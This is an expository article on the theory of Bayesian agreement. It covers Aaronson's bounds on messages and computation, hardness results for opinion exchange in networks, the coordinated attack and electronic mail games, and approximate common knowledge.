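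Suppose ε is 0.1 and Charlie's estimate is 0.4. If Alice says "high", everyone learns that her estimate is above 0.425. Charlie's new estimate is an average over the states in which she would have said "high", so it is also above 0.425.

The proof tracks the expected squares of Alice's, Bob's and Charlie's estimates. If Alice's and Bob's estimates differ by more than ε, at least one of them differs from Charlie's by more than ε/2. If Alice's does and it is her turn, her message changes Charlie's estimate. If Bob's does, then either it is still far from Charlie's when his turn comes, and his message changes Charlie's estimate, or Alice's message has already brought the two estimates closer by changing one of them. In every case, one of the expected squares increases by at least δε²/512 for each message Alice sends.

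Since none of the squares can exceed 1, the agents need at most 3,072/(δε²) messages. This is still O(1/(δε²)), but when ε and δ are both 0.1, the bound is about three million messages, compared with 1,000 for the version with real numbers. Aaronson did not try to reduce the constant, so the number actually needed may be far lower.

### More than two agents

In 1990 Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki extended the standard protocol to any number of agents who each talk only to certain others. They proved that everyone eventually agrees, as long as information can travel from every agent to every other and no link between agents permanently stops being used. Aaronson worked out how many messages this takes if the agents speak in a suitable order.

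His spanning-tree protocol picks one agent as a hub. The hub announces its current expectation first, and the messages travel outward link by link, with each agent waiting to hear from the one nearer the hub before speaking. The messages then travel back inward, with each agent waiting for those farther out, so that the hub's estimate comes to reflect what everyone has said. The agents repeat this cycle until every pair (ε, δ)-agrees, which takes

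O(Nd²/(δε²))

messages, where N is the number of agents and d is the diameter of the network, meaning the number of links between the two agents who are farthest apart.

The factor N appears because each cycle takes about 2N messages. The factor d² appears because agents who disagree may not be neighbors. If two agents differ by ε and the route between them through the hub has up to 2d links, some pair of neighbors on the route must differ by at least ε/(2d). The progress the proof guarantees depends on the square of that smaller difference.

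The shape of the network can therefore matter more than its size. If 99 agents each talk to a central one, d is 2 and Nd² is 400. If the 100 agents sit in a circle and talk only to their neighbors, d is 50 and Nd² is 250,000. The bound applies to each pair separately. To have all the pairs agree at once with probability 1 − δ, Aaronson divides δ by N², which multiplies the bound by 10,000 for 100 agents. He counts messages one at a time, but the conversation would take less time if many agents spoke at once.

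### A case where the standard protocol is slow

In his 2004 talk, Aaronson conjectured that the bound was tight and that no protocol could beat the standard one. The following year he published an example in which the standard protocol takes nearly as many messages as the bound allows, along with a new protocol meant to do better on it.

In the example, Alice tosses n coins, x₁ to xₙ, and Bob tosses n coins, y₁ to yₙ. Heads counts as +1 and tails as −1. They want to estimate

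1/2 + 2ε(x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + x₂y₂ + …),

cut off at 0 and 1. At the start, Alice knows only the first term, because every later one involves one of Bob's coins, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Bob does not know any of the terms, so his estimate is 1/2 and the gap is 2ε. When Alice announces her estimate, she reveals x₁. Bob can then work out both x₁ and x₁y₁, and the second of these puts him 2ε away from her again. His reply reveals y₁, which lets Alice work out x₁y₁ and y₁x₂, and the gap reopens. Each message resolves one disagreement and creates another of the same size.

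This continues until the agents have revealed all 2n coins or their estimates get close to 0 or 1. If ε is 0.01, each step is 0.02, so 25 steps in one direction would take an estimate from 1/2 to 0 or 1. But the steps go up and down at random, and a random walk takes about 25², or 625, steps on average to get that far. In general the number of steps is of order 1/ε², which is also the intuition behind the upper bound. Aaronson chooses a somewhat smaller n so that the estimates rarely get close to 0 or 1 early, and concludes that for δ = 1/2 the standard protocol needs Ω(1/(ε² log(1/ε))) messages.

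The alternative is the attenuated protocol, in which the agents deliberately make their messages less and less reliable. The gap reopens in the example because every message is fully informative, and the agents would be left with the full gap if they suddenly stopped. Aaronson reasoned that the disagreement caused by a drop in reliability is proportional to the square of the drop, so ten drops of a tenth each would together cause only a tenth as much disagreement as a single complete drop.

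Alice and Bob therefore each send one message of k = 8 ln(2/δ) bits. The i-th bit is the agent's i-th coin, except that with probability i/k the agent replaces it with a random bit, so the early bits are mostly reliable and the last is completely random. By Aaronson's theorem, these two messages are enough for (ε, δ)-agreement. For δ = 1/2, each agent sends about 11 bits, however small ε is.

The proof of that theorem has a gap, however. Its formula for Alice's final estimate contains Bob's true coins, but she has received only noisy copies of them. If both agents base their estimates on the copies, a wrong bit distorts the receiver's estimate but not the sender's, and these errors accumulate. With 11 bits each, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between their estimates is almost 5ε, compared with 2ε if they had exchanged no messages. Aaronson's second example, which uses one function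 for every value of ε, relies on the same argument. Alice and Bob could finish in two messages by each sending all their coins, but this would not reduce the number of bits. The example therefore shows that the standard protocol can be slow, but the proof does not show that the attenuated protocol is faster.

### What every protocol needs

The coin example applies only to the standard protocol. For protocols in general, Aaronson could prove only that Alice and Bob must sometimes exchange Ω(log(1/ε)) bits, if δ is not close to 1.

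The proof uses a simple quantity. Alice has a random number X between 0 and 1, Bob has another, Y, and they want to estimate the average of the two. Suppose that Alice has sent Bob t bits in total. She can have sent at most 2ᵗ different sequences. After a sequence that had probability p, the values of X that Bob still considers possible have a total length of p. The agents' estimates are within ε of each other only if X lies in a particular window of width 4ε, so the chance of agreement after this sequence is at most 4ε/p. Multiplying by p, the probability of the sequence, shows that each sequence contributes at most 4ε to the overall chance of agreement. All of them together contribute at most 4ε × 2ᵗ. This has to be at least 1 − δ, so

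t ≥ log₂((1 − δ)/ε) − 2.

The same argument applies to the bits that Bob sends to Alice.

This quantity cannot yield a much stronger result, because it is enough for each agent to send the first log₂(1/ε) binary digits of its number. In his talk, Aaronson remarked that O(log(1/ε)) steps are usually enough for "ordinary" functions and that he had to design a bizarre one to make the standard protocol slow.

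The table compares the two bounds for δ = 0.1.

| ε | Bits each agent must sometimes send, whatever the protocol | Messages that are always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 8 | 10,000,000 |

Aaronson listed this gap among his open problems in 2005. He asked whether any situation requires agents to exchange Ω(1/ε) or Ω(1/ε²) bits under every protocol, and whether the two-bit version needs more messages as δ shrinks.

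Both questions still seem to be open. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) noted that there had been little work on Bayesian reasoning with limited communication, and named Aaronson's paper as the exception. In June 2026 he spoke about new directions for this research at a Paris workshop for the theorem's fiftieth anniversary, but his blog post about it does not announce a better bound. The computer scientist Aran Nayebi, who also spoke there, studies many agents trying to agree on many quantities at once. His *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) presented a lower bound that grows with the number of agents and quantities, but still depends on ε only through log(1/ε). Two months later, Bedaywi and colleagues still cited Aaronson's paper as the source for the fact that agreement can be fast.

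## The computing cost of acting like a Bayesian

A bound of 1,000 messages is little help to Alice and Bob if each message takes them a billion years to calculate, as it might with so many possible states to consider. In the second half of the paper, Aaronson proves that bounded agents can hold this kind of conversation using an amount of computation that does not depend on how much they know. However, that amount is astronomical even for very rough agreement.

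### A stricter goal than agreement

Bounded agents can agree without any effort. If Alice and Bob both ignore their evidence and always say 1/2, they agree before either has sent a message. But they would have just as much reason to pick other numbers, and if Alice always said 1/3 and Bob always said 2/3, they would never agree. Aaronson therefore wants the agents to make a good-faith effort to reason like Bayesians. He does not specify how much effort is necessary, but he proposes a test and considers passing it certainly sufficient.

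In the test, a referee with unlimited computing power sees the true state of the world (including everything Alice and Bob know) and a transcript of their messages. The referee has to decide whether the transcript came from two perfect Bayesians or from two Bayesian wannabes. The wannabes pass if the probability that the referee answers "Bayesians" differs between the two cases by at most some small number ζ, such as 0.00001. Aaronson compares this to Alan Turing's argument that a perfect simulation of thinking is thinking.

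Alice has less information than the referee, so if the referee cannot tell the difference, neither can she. Even if she were a perfect Bayesian who knew that Bob was bounded and exactly how he calculated, this knowledge would hardly change her messages. Hanson's agents could keep disagreeing about each other's average errors, but here the errors are too small to matter.

The probabilities in the test are averages over states drawn from the prior, so the wannabes can pass even if their imitation fails badly in some very unlikely states.

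### What the agents can compute

Aaronson gives the agents two subroutines. One calculates the quantity of interest from a complete description of a state. In the example of the leaking roof, it would turn "tiles sound, timbers rotten" into $20,000. The other takes anything Alice or Bob might have observed and draws a random state consistent with it, using the probabilities the prior implies. Given that the tiles are sound, for instance, it would flip a coin to decide whether the timbers are rotten. Both subroutines can be slightly inaccurate without affecting the result.

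Aaronson measures the computation a conversation requires by counting calls to these subroutines, without including how long each call takes. He suggests that each call should take far less time than going through everything an agent knows, because people form opinions by going straight to the relevant facts.

He justifies the subroutines by arguing that without them, the agents could hardly form an opinion even before they started talking. He finds it debatable to assume that Alice can sample the states Bob would consider possible. But he argues that Aumann's theorem already assumes Alice knows Bob's partition, so she should be able to sample from it as well as Bob can.

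An agent can know a partition and still find it hard to sample from its cells. Suppose the state is a pair of large prime numbers and Bob sees only their product. Alice knows which pairs belong to the same cell, but to sample from Bob's cell she would have to factor the product, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. Bob could not factor it either, so he would struggle to estimate even the last digit of the smaller prime. Aaronson's theorem does not cover such cases, because it applies to agents who can already form opinions on their own and bounds the extra computation a conversation requires.

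### Hiding small errors with noise

Sampling gives Alice only an approximation of her exact Bayesian estimate, so she may send the wrong message in the two-bit version of the protocol. Suppose she should say "high" if her estimate is above 0.425 and "medium" if it is not. If her exact estimate differs from 0.425 only in the hundredth decimal place, she would need an astronomical number of samples to find out which word to use. The referee knows the exact estimate and would notice a wrong word. Aaronson calls this a knife-edge problem, and he points out that in some situations Alice's estimate is very close to a cutoff nearly every time.

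His solution is the smoothed standard protocol, in which all agents, including perfect Bayesians, add random noise to their messages. Alice rounds her estimate to a fine grid and adds a random number between −w and w, where w is between ε/50 and ε/40. This number is most likely to be zero, and the probability falls linearly to zero at −w and w.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and w is 0.002. If Alice's exact estimate is 0.4 and her approximation is 0.40002, the messages she might send and their probabilities are almost the same in both cases. The referee's advantage from seeing one message is at most the error divided by w, which is 1% here. More samples would reduce this advantage further.

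The noise is too small to prevent agreement. The proof again uses Charlie, the imaginary observer who hears only the messages. After Alice speaks, his estimate differs from hers by at most 4w, which is at most ε/10, and after Bob speaks, it is within the same distance of Bob's. If Alice's and Bob's estimates differ by more than ε, Charlie's must move by more than 0.8ε between their messages. As in the earlier proof, the expected square of Charlie's estimate cannot keep rising, so the agents (ε, δ)-agree after at most 2/(δε²) messages.

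With ε and δ both 0.1, this is 2,000 messages. If ζ is 0.00001, each message takes about 40 bits, for a total of 80,000 bits. The bound for the two-bit version is about six million bits.

### The sampling tree

Alice's first message is easy to produce. She draws K states from her own cell, averages the quantity over them, and adds the noise.

To interpret Alice's message, Bob needs to know what she would have estimated in each state he considers possible. He draws K states from his own cell. For each of these, he draws K more from the cell Alice would have been in and averages the quantity over them to estimate what she would have said. He then weights each of his K states by how well Alice's message fits it. Here is an example with three of his states, where the message is 0.500 and w is 0.002.

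| Bob's sampled state | Alice's estimate in that state | Weight | Value of the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.500 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.501 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.510 | 0 | 0.4 |

Bob gives the third state no weight because the noise could not have turned 0.510 into 0.500. If these were his only samples, his new estimate would be the weighted average, (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2)/1.5 = 0.6.

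The noise tapers off so that the weights change gradually. If every value between −0.002 and 0.002 were equally likely, a state in which Alice would have estimated 0.5019 would get full weight, and one in which she would have estimated 0.5021 would get none. A tiny sampling error could then make Bob discard a state that he should have kept, as it could without noise. Noise with a bell-shaped distribution would also work, but Aaronson found it harder to analyze.

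When Bob replies, Alice needs to know what he would have said in each of her K sampled states. This depends on how he would have interpreted her first message, and therefore on what he would have expected her to estimate in each state he would have considered possible. She therefore needs three layers of samples, and each further message adds another layer.

Each agent draws all these samples before the conversation begins, arranged as a tree. Alice's tree has her own situation at the root and K branches at every node, and its levels alternate between states that she would consider possible and states that Bob would. For a conversation of R messages, the tree contains

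K + K² + … + Kᴿ

samples. With ε and δ both 1/2, the bound on R is 16. Even if K were only 1,000, there would be about 10⁴⁸ samples.

### Where the exponent comes from

K has to be far larger than 1,000 because the agents cannot sample directly from the states that fit the messages. They can only sample from their original cells and hope that some of the sampled states fit. If each message fits only 1% of the states that fit the earlier messages, then only one sample in a million is still useful after three messages.

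When few samples at a node are useful, errors in their weights have a large effect on the average. In Aaronson's proof, each level of the tree can multiply the errors from the level below by roughly (11/w)^(R/2), or by (11/w)^(R²/2) over R levels. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of random samples, so K must be about (11/w)^(R²)/ζ² to compensate.

The whole tree has about Kᴿ samples, which raises the exponent from R² to R³. Since R can be as large as 2/(δε²), R³ can be as large as 8/(δ³ε⁶). With w at least ε/50, Aaronson puts the number of subroutine calls at about

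exp(8 ln(550/ε)/(δ³ε⁶) + 4 ln(1/ζ)/(δε²)).

His final formula for K seems to omit most of the powers of ln K that appear in the proof. Restoring them would increase the exponent by a logarithmic factor.

This calculation does not involve n, the number of bits that the agents know, because neither the number of messages nor K depends on it. K does not depend on n because the accuracy of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. An opinion poll of 1,000 people, for example, is about as accurate for a country as for a city. More knowledge can slow the conversation only by making each subroutine call slower.

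### Is the simulation efficient?

Aaronson calculates that the bound exceeds 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ calls, a number with more than 11,000 digits, when ε and δ are both 1/2. When both are 0.1, his formula gives a number with about 30 billion digits. If a state consists of 10,000 bits, there are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, so agents who could look up the probability of each state would need less computation to go through them all.

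At the start of the paper, Aaronson says that resources should scale reasonably with the parameters of the problem, including the number of bits, the desired accuracy and the probability of success. The simulation scales very well with the number of bits but badly with accuracy, since halving ε multiplies the exponent by more than 64. It is therefore fair to call the simulation efficient only if ε and δ stay fixed while the agents' knowledge grows. Aaronson accepts that the procedure is not practical, but his conclusion that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement is stronger than this theorem can support.

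He gives two reasons for optimism. One is that computer scientists often improve a hopelessly slow method once they know a problem is tractable in principle. He conjectures that the factor of 1/(δ³ε⁶) in the exponent could come down to 1/(δ²ε⁴) or even 1/(δε²). But even 1/(δε²) is 1,000 when ε and δ are both 0.1, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits.

The other reason is that real agents can probably sample states that fit the messages they have heard, at least to some extent, since they start the conversation with some ability to sample and have had conversations before. They would then not need to draw so many useless samples. However, an agent with this ability could already do much of the Bayesian updating that the theorem is supposed to make possible. Aaronson left open whether any simulation could run in time polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. Nayebi later extended the sampling trees to more agents and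 more tasks.

Bedaywi and colleagues design a conversation that leads to a good action, instead of imitating a Bayesian one. An algorithm first picks a limited number of yes-or-no questions about each agent's observation, so that in any short conversation the answers are nearly as useful as the full observations. The agents then answer the questions.

The time this takes is polynomial in 1/ε and in the number of possible observations. The trade-off is the reverse of Aaronson's: accuracy is cheap, but knowledge is expensive, because an agent who knows 10,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible observations. The conversation may also be much longer than necessary. If the shortest one that always leads to the best action takes c bits, no polynomial-time algorithm can in general find one with fewer than 2^(c−2) bits, unless P = NP. (P = NP would mean that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly,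 it can also find one quickly. Most computer scientists believe this is false.)

### Groups of agents

In a larger group, agents also have to keep track of where opinions came from. Suppose Alice hears from Bob and Carol, who have both listened to Dave. If she treats their opinions as independent, she counts Dave's evidence twice.

*Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) studies a simple model of group decision making. A statement is either true or false, with equal prior probability, and each agent has one private piece of evidence for or against it. In every round, each agent tells the agents who observe her which answer she thinks is more likely. Everybody knows who observes whom and how reliable each type of evidence is.

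The first two rounds require little computation. The agents' first announcements reveal their private evidence, and in the second round each agent adds up the evidence of those she observes. In the third round she has to interpret announcements that may have overlapping sources. Hązła and colleagues proved that this can be NP-hard, so a fast method for it could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

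The proof turns a known hard problem into a conversation. In that problem, you are given a map of roads and junctions and must choose junctions so that every road has a chosen junction on at least one end. It is NP-hard to tell maps where 85% of the junctions are enough from maps where at least 99.9% are needed.

The proof assigns an agent to each junction and another to each road. The junction agents have private evidence, and each road agent observes the agents at the two junctions it connects. The probabilities are chosen so that a road agent announces "true" exactly when at least one of those two agents has evidence for "true". Alice observes the road agents but not the junction agents, and all the road agents announce "true".

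Alice can conclude that the junctions with evidence for "true" cover every road, but she doesn't know how many there are. If three roads form a triangle, there must be at least two, but if they all meet at one junction, there might be only one. Her belief should depend on how many pieces of evidence favor "true", so she has to know how small a set of junctions can cover the map. With one more agent to adjust the balance of evidence, she should be almost certain of "true" if only very large sets cover the map, and almost certain of "false" if 85% of the junctions are enough. If she could calculate her belief quickly, she could also solve the map problem quickly.

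### PSPACE-hardness

A year later, Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*, proved a stronger result for the same model. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. It includes every problem in NP and probably many harder ones. A problem is PSPACE-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

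In the standard example of such a problem, two players take turns setting the variables in a logical formula to true or false. The first player wins if the formula ends up true, and otherwise the second wins. Deciding who can force a win is harder than finding one set of values that makes the formula true, because the first player needs a response to every move the second might make.

The proof starts with a one-player game. The agents' private evidence represents the values of the variables, and an observer sees only announcements showing that certain checks on those values came out as required. She does not know the values, so she must consider every combination. Apart from a common factor, each combination adds about 0.6ᵇ to the weight of "false". A combination that satisfies the formula adds about 0.9ᵇ to the weight of "true", while any other adds about 0.4ᵇ.

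The number b is a large multiple of the number of variables, so a single satisfying combination can outweigh everything else. With 20 variables and b = 100, there are about a million combinations, but just one that satisfies the formula gives "true" about 400 billion times the total weight of "false". The observer should therefore be almost certain of "true" if the formula has a solution, and of "false" if it does not.

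Hązła and colleagues account for the second player by adding a second observer, who sees the values of fewer variables. Intermediate agents connect her to the first observer's conclusion without revealing it. These agents also shift the weights so that her belief depends on whether the first player has a winning reply to every choice by the second player. Each further turn in the game requires another observer. When the last observer forms her belief, the hidden values almost certainly record a game in which the winner followed a winning strategy, and her belief should match the result. The number of agents is only polynomial in the size of the formula.

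### Why this does not contradict Aaronson

Aaronson's agents only approximate Bayesian estimates, but that doesn't explain why their task is easier. Hązła and colleagues proved that even telling whether an agent's belief should be close to 0 or close to 1 is PSPACE-hard. The 2017 paper shows that approximating beliefs is still NP-hard when agents announce probabilities instead of a simple "true" or "false".

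Aaronson's subroutines would not help much either. Both are easy to provide in the network model for an agent like Alice, who has no private evidence. A coin flip decides whether the statement is true, and each agent's evidence is then drawn at random. But finding evidence that fits the announcements is hard. Aaronson's agents have the same difficulty and overcome it by drawing enormous numbers of samples.

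The number of samples the agents need is exponential in a power of the number of messages. For two agents with fixed ε and δ, the number of messages has a fixed limit, so the amount of computation does too. In the hard networks, the observer hears from more agents as the formula or the map gets larger, so the same method would take exponentially longer.

The two results also treat rare events differently. Aaronson's referee test averages over the prior, but Hązła and colleagues consider the worst case, and the announcements in their proofs have exponentially small probability. They leave open whether the calculation is hard for announcements that have a reasonable chance of occurring. They suggest their result hints at a computational explanation for why honest people disagree, but that explanation remains tentative until this question is answered.

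In some networks, agents can do the Bayesian calculation quickly even in the worst case. The general method in the 2017 paper lists every combination of private evidence, works out what everyone would have announced, and crosses out the combinations that do not match the announcements an agent observed. When each agent's evidence takes one of two values, going from 10 agents to 20 multiplies the bound on the method's running time by about four million. But if every agent directly observes everyone who could have influenced the people she observes, she can keep a separate list for each person she observes, and the time becomes polynomial. A committee in which everyone hears everyone else meets this condition. The time is also polynomial if only a fixed number of agents can influence any one agent, however large the network is.

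### Priors that split into independent parts

Bhattacharya (2022), in *Posteriors in Limited Time*, looks for a condition on the prior that makes exact updating fast. If a state consists of m yes-or-no facts, an agent who applies Bayes' formula directly has to add up about 2ᵐ⁻¹ terms. Bhattacharya argues that the agent can finish in polynomial time only if the prior is factorizable, meaning that the facts split into independent blocks. The agent can then ignore every block except the relevant one. A person buying a house, for example, might need to look only at recent sales in the same neighborhood.

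For example, a prior over two coin tosses is factorizable if all four outcomes have probability 1/4. It is not factorizable if heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails have probabilities 1/6, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/12, because the first toss then gives information about the second.

Factorizability helps, but it is not necessary. Bhattacharya's proof assumes the agent adds up the terms one by one, and other methods can be much faster. Suppose whether it rains on a given day depends only on whether it rained the day before. No block of days is independent of the rest, so the prior is not factorizable. But an agent who knows it rained on day 1 can work out the probability of rain on day 100 by updating the probability one day at a time, in 99 short steps.

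Bhattacharya also argues that limited time makes Aumann's theorem nearly trivial. According to this argument, agents must check that their prior is factorizable before they rely on it, and they can do so only if they can tell every state apart. They would then have the same complete information and would agree anyway. But the argument assumes that agents learn about the prior through their partitions, whereas in Aumann's framework they know it from the start. They can therefore check whether it is factorizable without knowing which state is true, although checking 2ᵐ states could take a very long time.

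## Noisy messages and approximate common knowledge

In the conversations so far, every message arrives and both agents know it did. If messages can get lost, Alice and Bob cannot gain common knowledge of each other's estimates by talking, so Aumann's theorem no longer applies. Their estimates may still end up close, and how close depends on how near they come to common knowledge, which researchers measure in several ways.

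### Why an unreliable channel cannot create common knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain the difficulty with a problem that Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals are camped on separate hills. They will win if they attack together, but either would lose alone. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. He will not attack unless he knows that B received it, so B sends back a confirmation. B then needs to know that the confirmation arrived, and so on.

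No number of confirmations is enough to guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan guaranteed one after a certain number of deliveries, and take the smallest such number. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The other general must then attack even if it didn't, or the sender would sometimes attack alone. So the last message was unnecessary, and the number was not the smallest after all. The number cannot be zero either, because B would not have heard of the plan.

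Each delivered message adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows", and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels. *Common knowledge revisited* states Halpern and Moses's general result that if communication is not guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have without any communication.

The generals can do better if they accept a small risk of attacking separately. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, study a method by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch that takes R rounds of messages. One general secretly picks a random number from 1 to R and includes it in his messages. Each general keeps track of how many levels of knowledge the messages have given him, and attacks if he knows the secret number and his level has reached it. The two levels never differ by more than one, so at most one value of the secret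 number can make one general attack without the other. The risk is at most 1/R, even if the enemy chooses which messengers to capture, as long as he cannot read the messages. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no method can do better, so reducing the risk to 1% takes 100 rounds.

### The electronic mail game

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, the economist Ariel Rubinstein (1989) showed that even a great many levels of knowledge can lead to different behavior from common knowledge. In his example, two players want to coordinate, but only one of them knows the situation they are in. The version below uses simplified payoffs and takes its prior probabilities from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

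Alice and Bob each decide whether to invest in a project, which is sound with probability 0.49. If it is sound and both invest, each gains 10. Otherwise, anyone who invests loses 20, and anyone who stays out gets 0. An agent should therefore invest only if she is more than 2/3 sure that the project is sound and the other agent will invest.

Only Alice learns whether the project is sound. If it is, her computer automatically emails Bob's, his computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until an email gets lost. Each email has a 1% chance of getting lost, so the computers send 100 emails on average. Alice and Bob can each see how many emails their own computer sent.

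Bob stays out if he receives nothing, because the project is then about 99% likely to be unsound. Suppose that Alice's computer sent one email and got no reply. Either her email got lost, which had a probability of 0.01, or Bob's confirmation did, which had a probability of 0.99 × 0.01. Alice therefore thinks there is a 50.25% chance that Bob received nothing and is staying out, so she stays out too.

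The same reasoning applies to Bob if his computer sent one confirmation and got no reply. He thinks Alice is slightly more likely than not to be in the position just described. The argument continues through every possible number of emails, so neither agent ever invests. After 100 emails, both know that the project is sound, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels. With common knowledge, they could both have invested and gained 10.

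They would also have done better with a single email and no confirmations. Alice could then invest whenever the project was sound, and Bob could invest whenever he received the email. Alice would be 99% sure that Bob was investing, and her expected gain would be 9.7. The confirmations give both agents more information but rule out this arrangement, because an agent cannot ignore a missing reply. Morris (1999) makes the general point in *Approximate common knowledge revisited* that better information can make coordination harder.

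### Common p-belief

Agreeing on an estimate is less demanding than coordinating an action. In *Common Knowledge and Consensus with Noisy Communication*, Koessler (2000) proved that noisy private messages never create common knowledge, but that agents can still reach a consensus if the protocol gives everyone a fair chance to communicate and the language is rich enough. Sometimes timing is the only obstacle to common knowledge. In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) define common knowledge between agents at different moments, such as when each finishes processing a message. They use this definition to show that agents can reach exact agreement in conversations where common knowledge in the usual sense never arises.

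Another approach replaces knowledge with confident belief. An agent p-believes an event if she gives it a probability of at least p. The event is common p-belief if both agents p-believe it, both p-believe that both p-believe it, and so on without end. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, introduced this idea and proved that if the agents' posteriors for some event are common p-belief, they differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved the bound to

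1 − p.

Neeman's proof resembles Aumann's. Aumann's set M consists of whole cells of both partitions. In Neeman's proof, each agent has her own set of cells, and the two sets overlap but need not coincide. The overlap contains at least a fraction p of each set's probability. Let m be the event's probability within the overlap. Each agent's posterior is the event's probability within her own set. This is at least pm, even if the event never happens outside the overlap, and at most pm + (1 − p), even if it always does. The two posteriors therefore differ by at most 1 − p.

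An example with three states shows that the bound cannot be improved. Let p be 0.9, and let states 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. Alice's cells are {1,2} and {3}, Bob's are {1} and {2,3}, the event is {1,2}, and the true state is 2. Alice is certain of the event, while Bob's posterior is 0.9. Whenever the state is 2, they have these posteriors and each is 90% sure that the state is 2. The posteriors are therefore common 0.9-belief, and they differ by exactly 0.1.

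In the electronic mail game, it is never common p-belief that the project is sound for any p of 1/2 or more, which is why nobody invests. Yet Alice and Bob rarely disagree about whether it is sound. Once Bob receives one email, both are certain that it is. They disagree only if the first email gets lost, which happens with probability about 0.5%.

Morris explains this with a weaker condition that John Geanakoplos introduced. An event is weak common p-belief if it would be common p-belief among agents who ignored some of their information. If Alice and Bob ignored all the confirmations, they would be back in the single-email case, so the project's soundness is weak common 0.99-belief whenever Bob receives the first email. Weak common p-belief of the posteriors is enough to keep them within 2(1 − p) of each other. Morris also proved a partial converse: if an event is not weak common p-belief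 in any state, there is some quantity between 0 and 1 on which the agents' estimates differ by (1 − p)/2 whenever the event happens. (This requires the event to be finite and to combine one fact that Alice can recognize with one that Bob can.)

### (δ, ε)-common knowledge

These results assume that the states can be listed one by one, which rules out continuous quantities such as temperature. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, remove this restriction with a definition that relaxes Aumann's in two ways. In Aumann's definition, an event A is common knowledge if the true state lies in a set B that consists of whole cells of both partitions and lies entirely inside A. The new definition allows small errors in both requirements:

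- Each agent has some set of whole cells that differs from B by a probability of at most δ × P(B).
- The part of B outside A has a probability of at most ε × P(B).

A is then (δ, ε)-common knowledge on B. Unlike the δ and ε in (ε, δ)-agreement, these measure departures from common knowledge. If both are zero, the definition reduces to Aumann's.

Suppose it is (δ, ε)-common knowledge that Alice's posterior lies in one interval and Bob's in another. Pawlowitsch and colleagues proved that if 3δ + 2ε is at most 1, the distance between the intervals is at most

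(2δ + ε)/(1 + δ).

If each interval is a single number, the bound applies to the disagreement itself. Intervals are necessary in continuous settings, where any exact posterior usually has probability zero. The bound also applies to estimates of any quantity between 0 and 1. The proof shows that each agent has a set of cells in which her estimate stays within her interval, and that the overlap of these sets makes up at least (1 − δ − ε)/(1 + δ) of each one. Neeman's argument, with this fraction in place of p, then gives the bound.

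For example, suppose δ is 0.02, ε is 0.03, and Alice's interval runs from 0.60 to 0.65. The bound is 0.07/1.02, or about 0.069, so at least part of Bob's interval must lie between 0.53 and 0.72.

We can use the three-state example to compare this bound with Neeman's, which is based on common p-belief. Let B be {2}, the only state in which the posteriors are 1 and 0.9. Alice's closest set of cells is {1,2}, which adds a probability of 1/11 to B's 9/11, so δ is 1/9. For Bob, δ is also 1/9, and ε is zero. The bound is then 0.2, while the actual gap and Neeman's bound are both 0.1.

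The new definition's advantage is therefore generality, not precision. It is close to weak common p-belief, and Pawlowitsch and colleagues show how to convert one into the other. Like weak common p-belief, it suits questions about agreement but not coordination. In the electronic mail game, for example, let B be the event that the project is sound. Alice always knows whether B holds, and Bob misses it only when the first email gets lost, so B is (0.01, 0)-common knowledge even though neither of them invests.

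### A version based on average error

Pawlowitsch and colleagues also measure how well each agent can guess the other's estimate. Let X be the quantity that Alice and Bob are estimating, and suppose that each can guess the other's estimate with an average squared error of at most ε. The average squared gap between their estimates is then at most

2√(ε × variance of X).

To see why, call the estimates a and b, let a′ be Bob's best guess of a, and let b′ be Alice's best guess of b. If we measure X from its average, the properties of conditional expectations give

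expected (a − b)² = expected X × [(a − a′) + (b − b′)].

The typical (root-mean-square) size of each guessing error is at most √ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected product of X and either error is at most √ε times the standard deviation of X, so the two expected products add up to at most 2√ε times that standard deviation.

A local version covers agents who can guess each other's estimates well only if they suppose that some event B has happened. If each agent can recognize B to within δ, the average squared gap between their actual estimates, taken over B, is at most

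64δm² + 4m√ε,

where m is the largest size that X can have. For a quantity between 0 and 1, this is useless once δ reaches 1/64, because the squared gap can never exceed 1 anyway. Subtracting 1/2 from X leaves the gap unchanged but halves m, which improves the bound to 16δ + 2√ε. With δ at 0.001 and ε at 0.0001, it is 0.036, which still allows a typical gap of 0.19.

### Sending estimates back and forth through noise

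The bound based on average error also applies to a noisy version of the standard protocol, in which each agent hears the other's current estimate in every round plus a random error with variance at most ε. If Alice guessed Bob's estimate by taking the number she hears and correcting for any known average error, her average squared error would be at most ε. Her best guess is at least as accurate. Pawlowitsch and colleagues proved that the estimates the agents converge to satisfy the same bound for any noise distribution.

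For an event with a prior probability of 1/2, the variance of X is 1/4, and the bound on the average squared gap equals the standard deviation of the noise.

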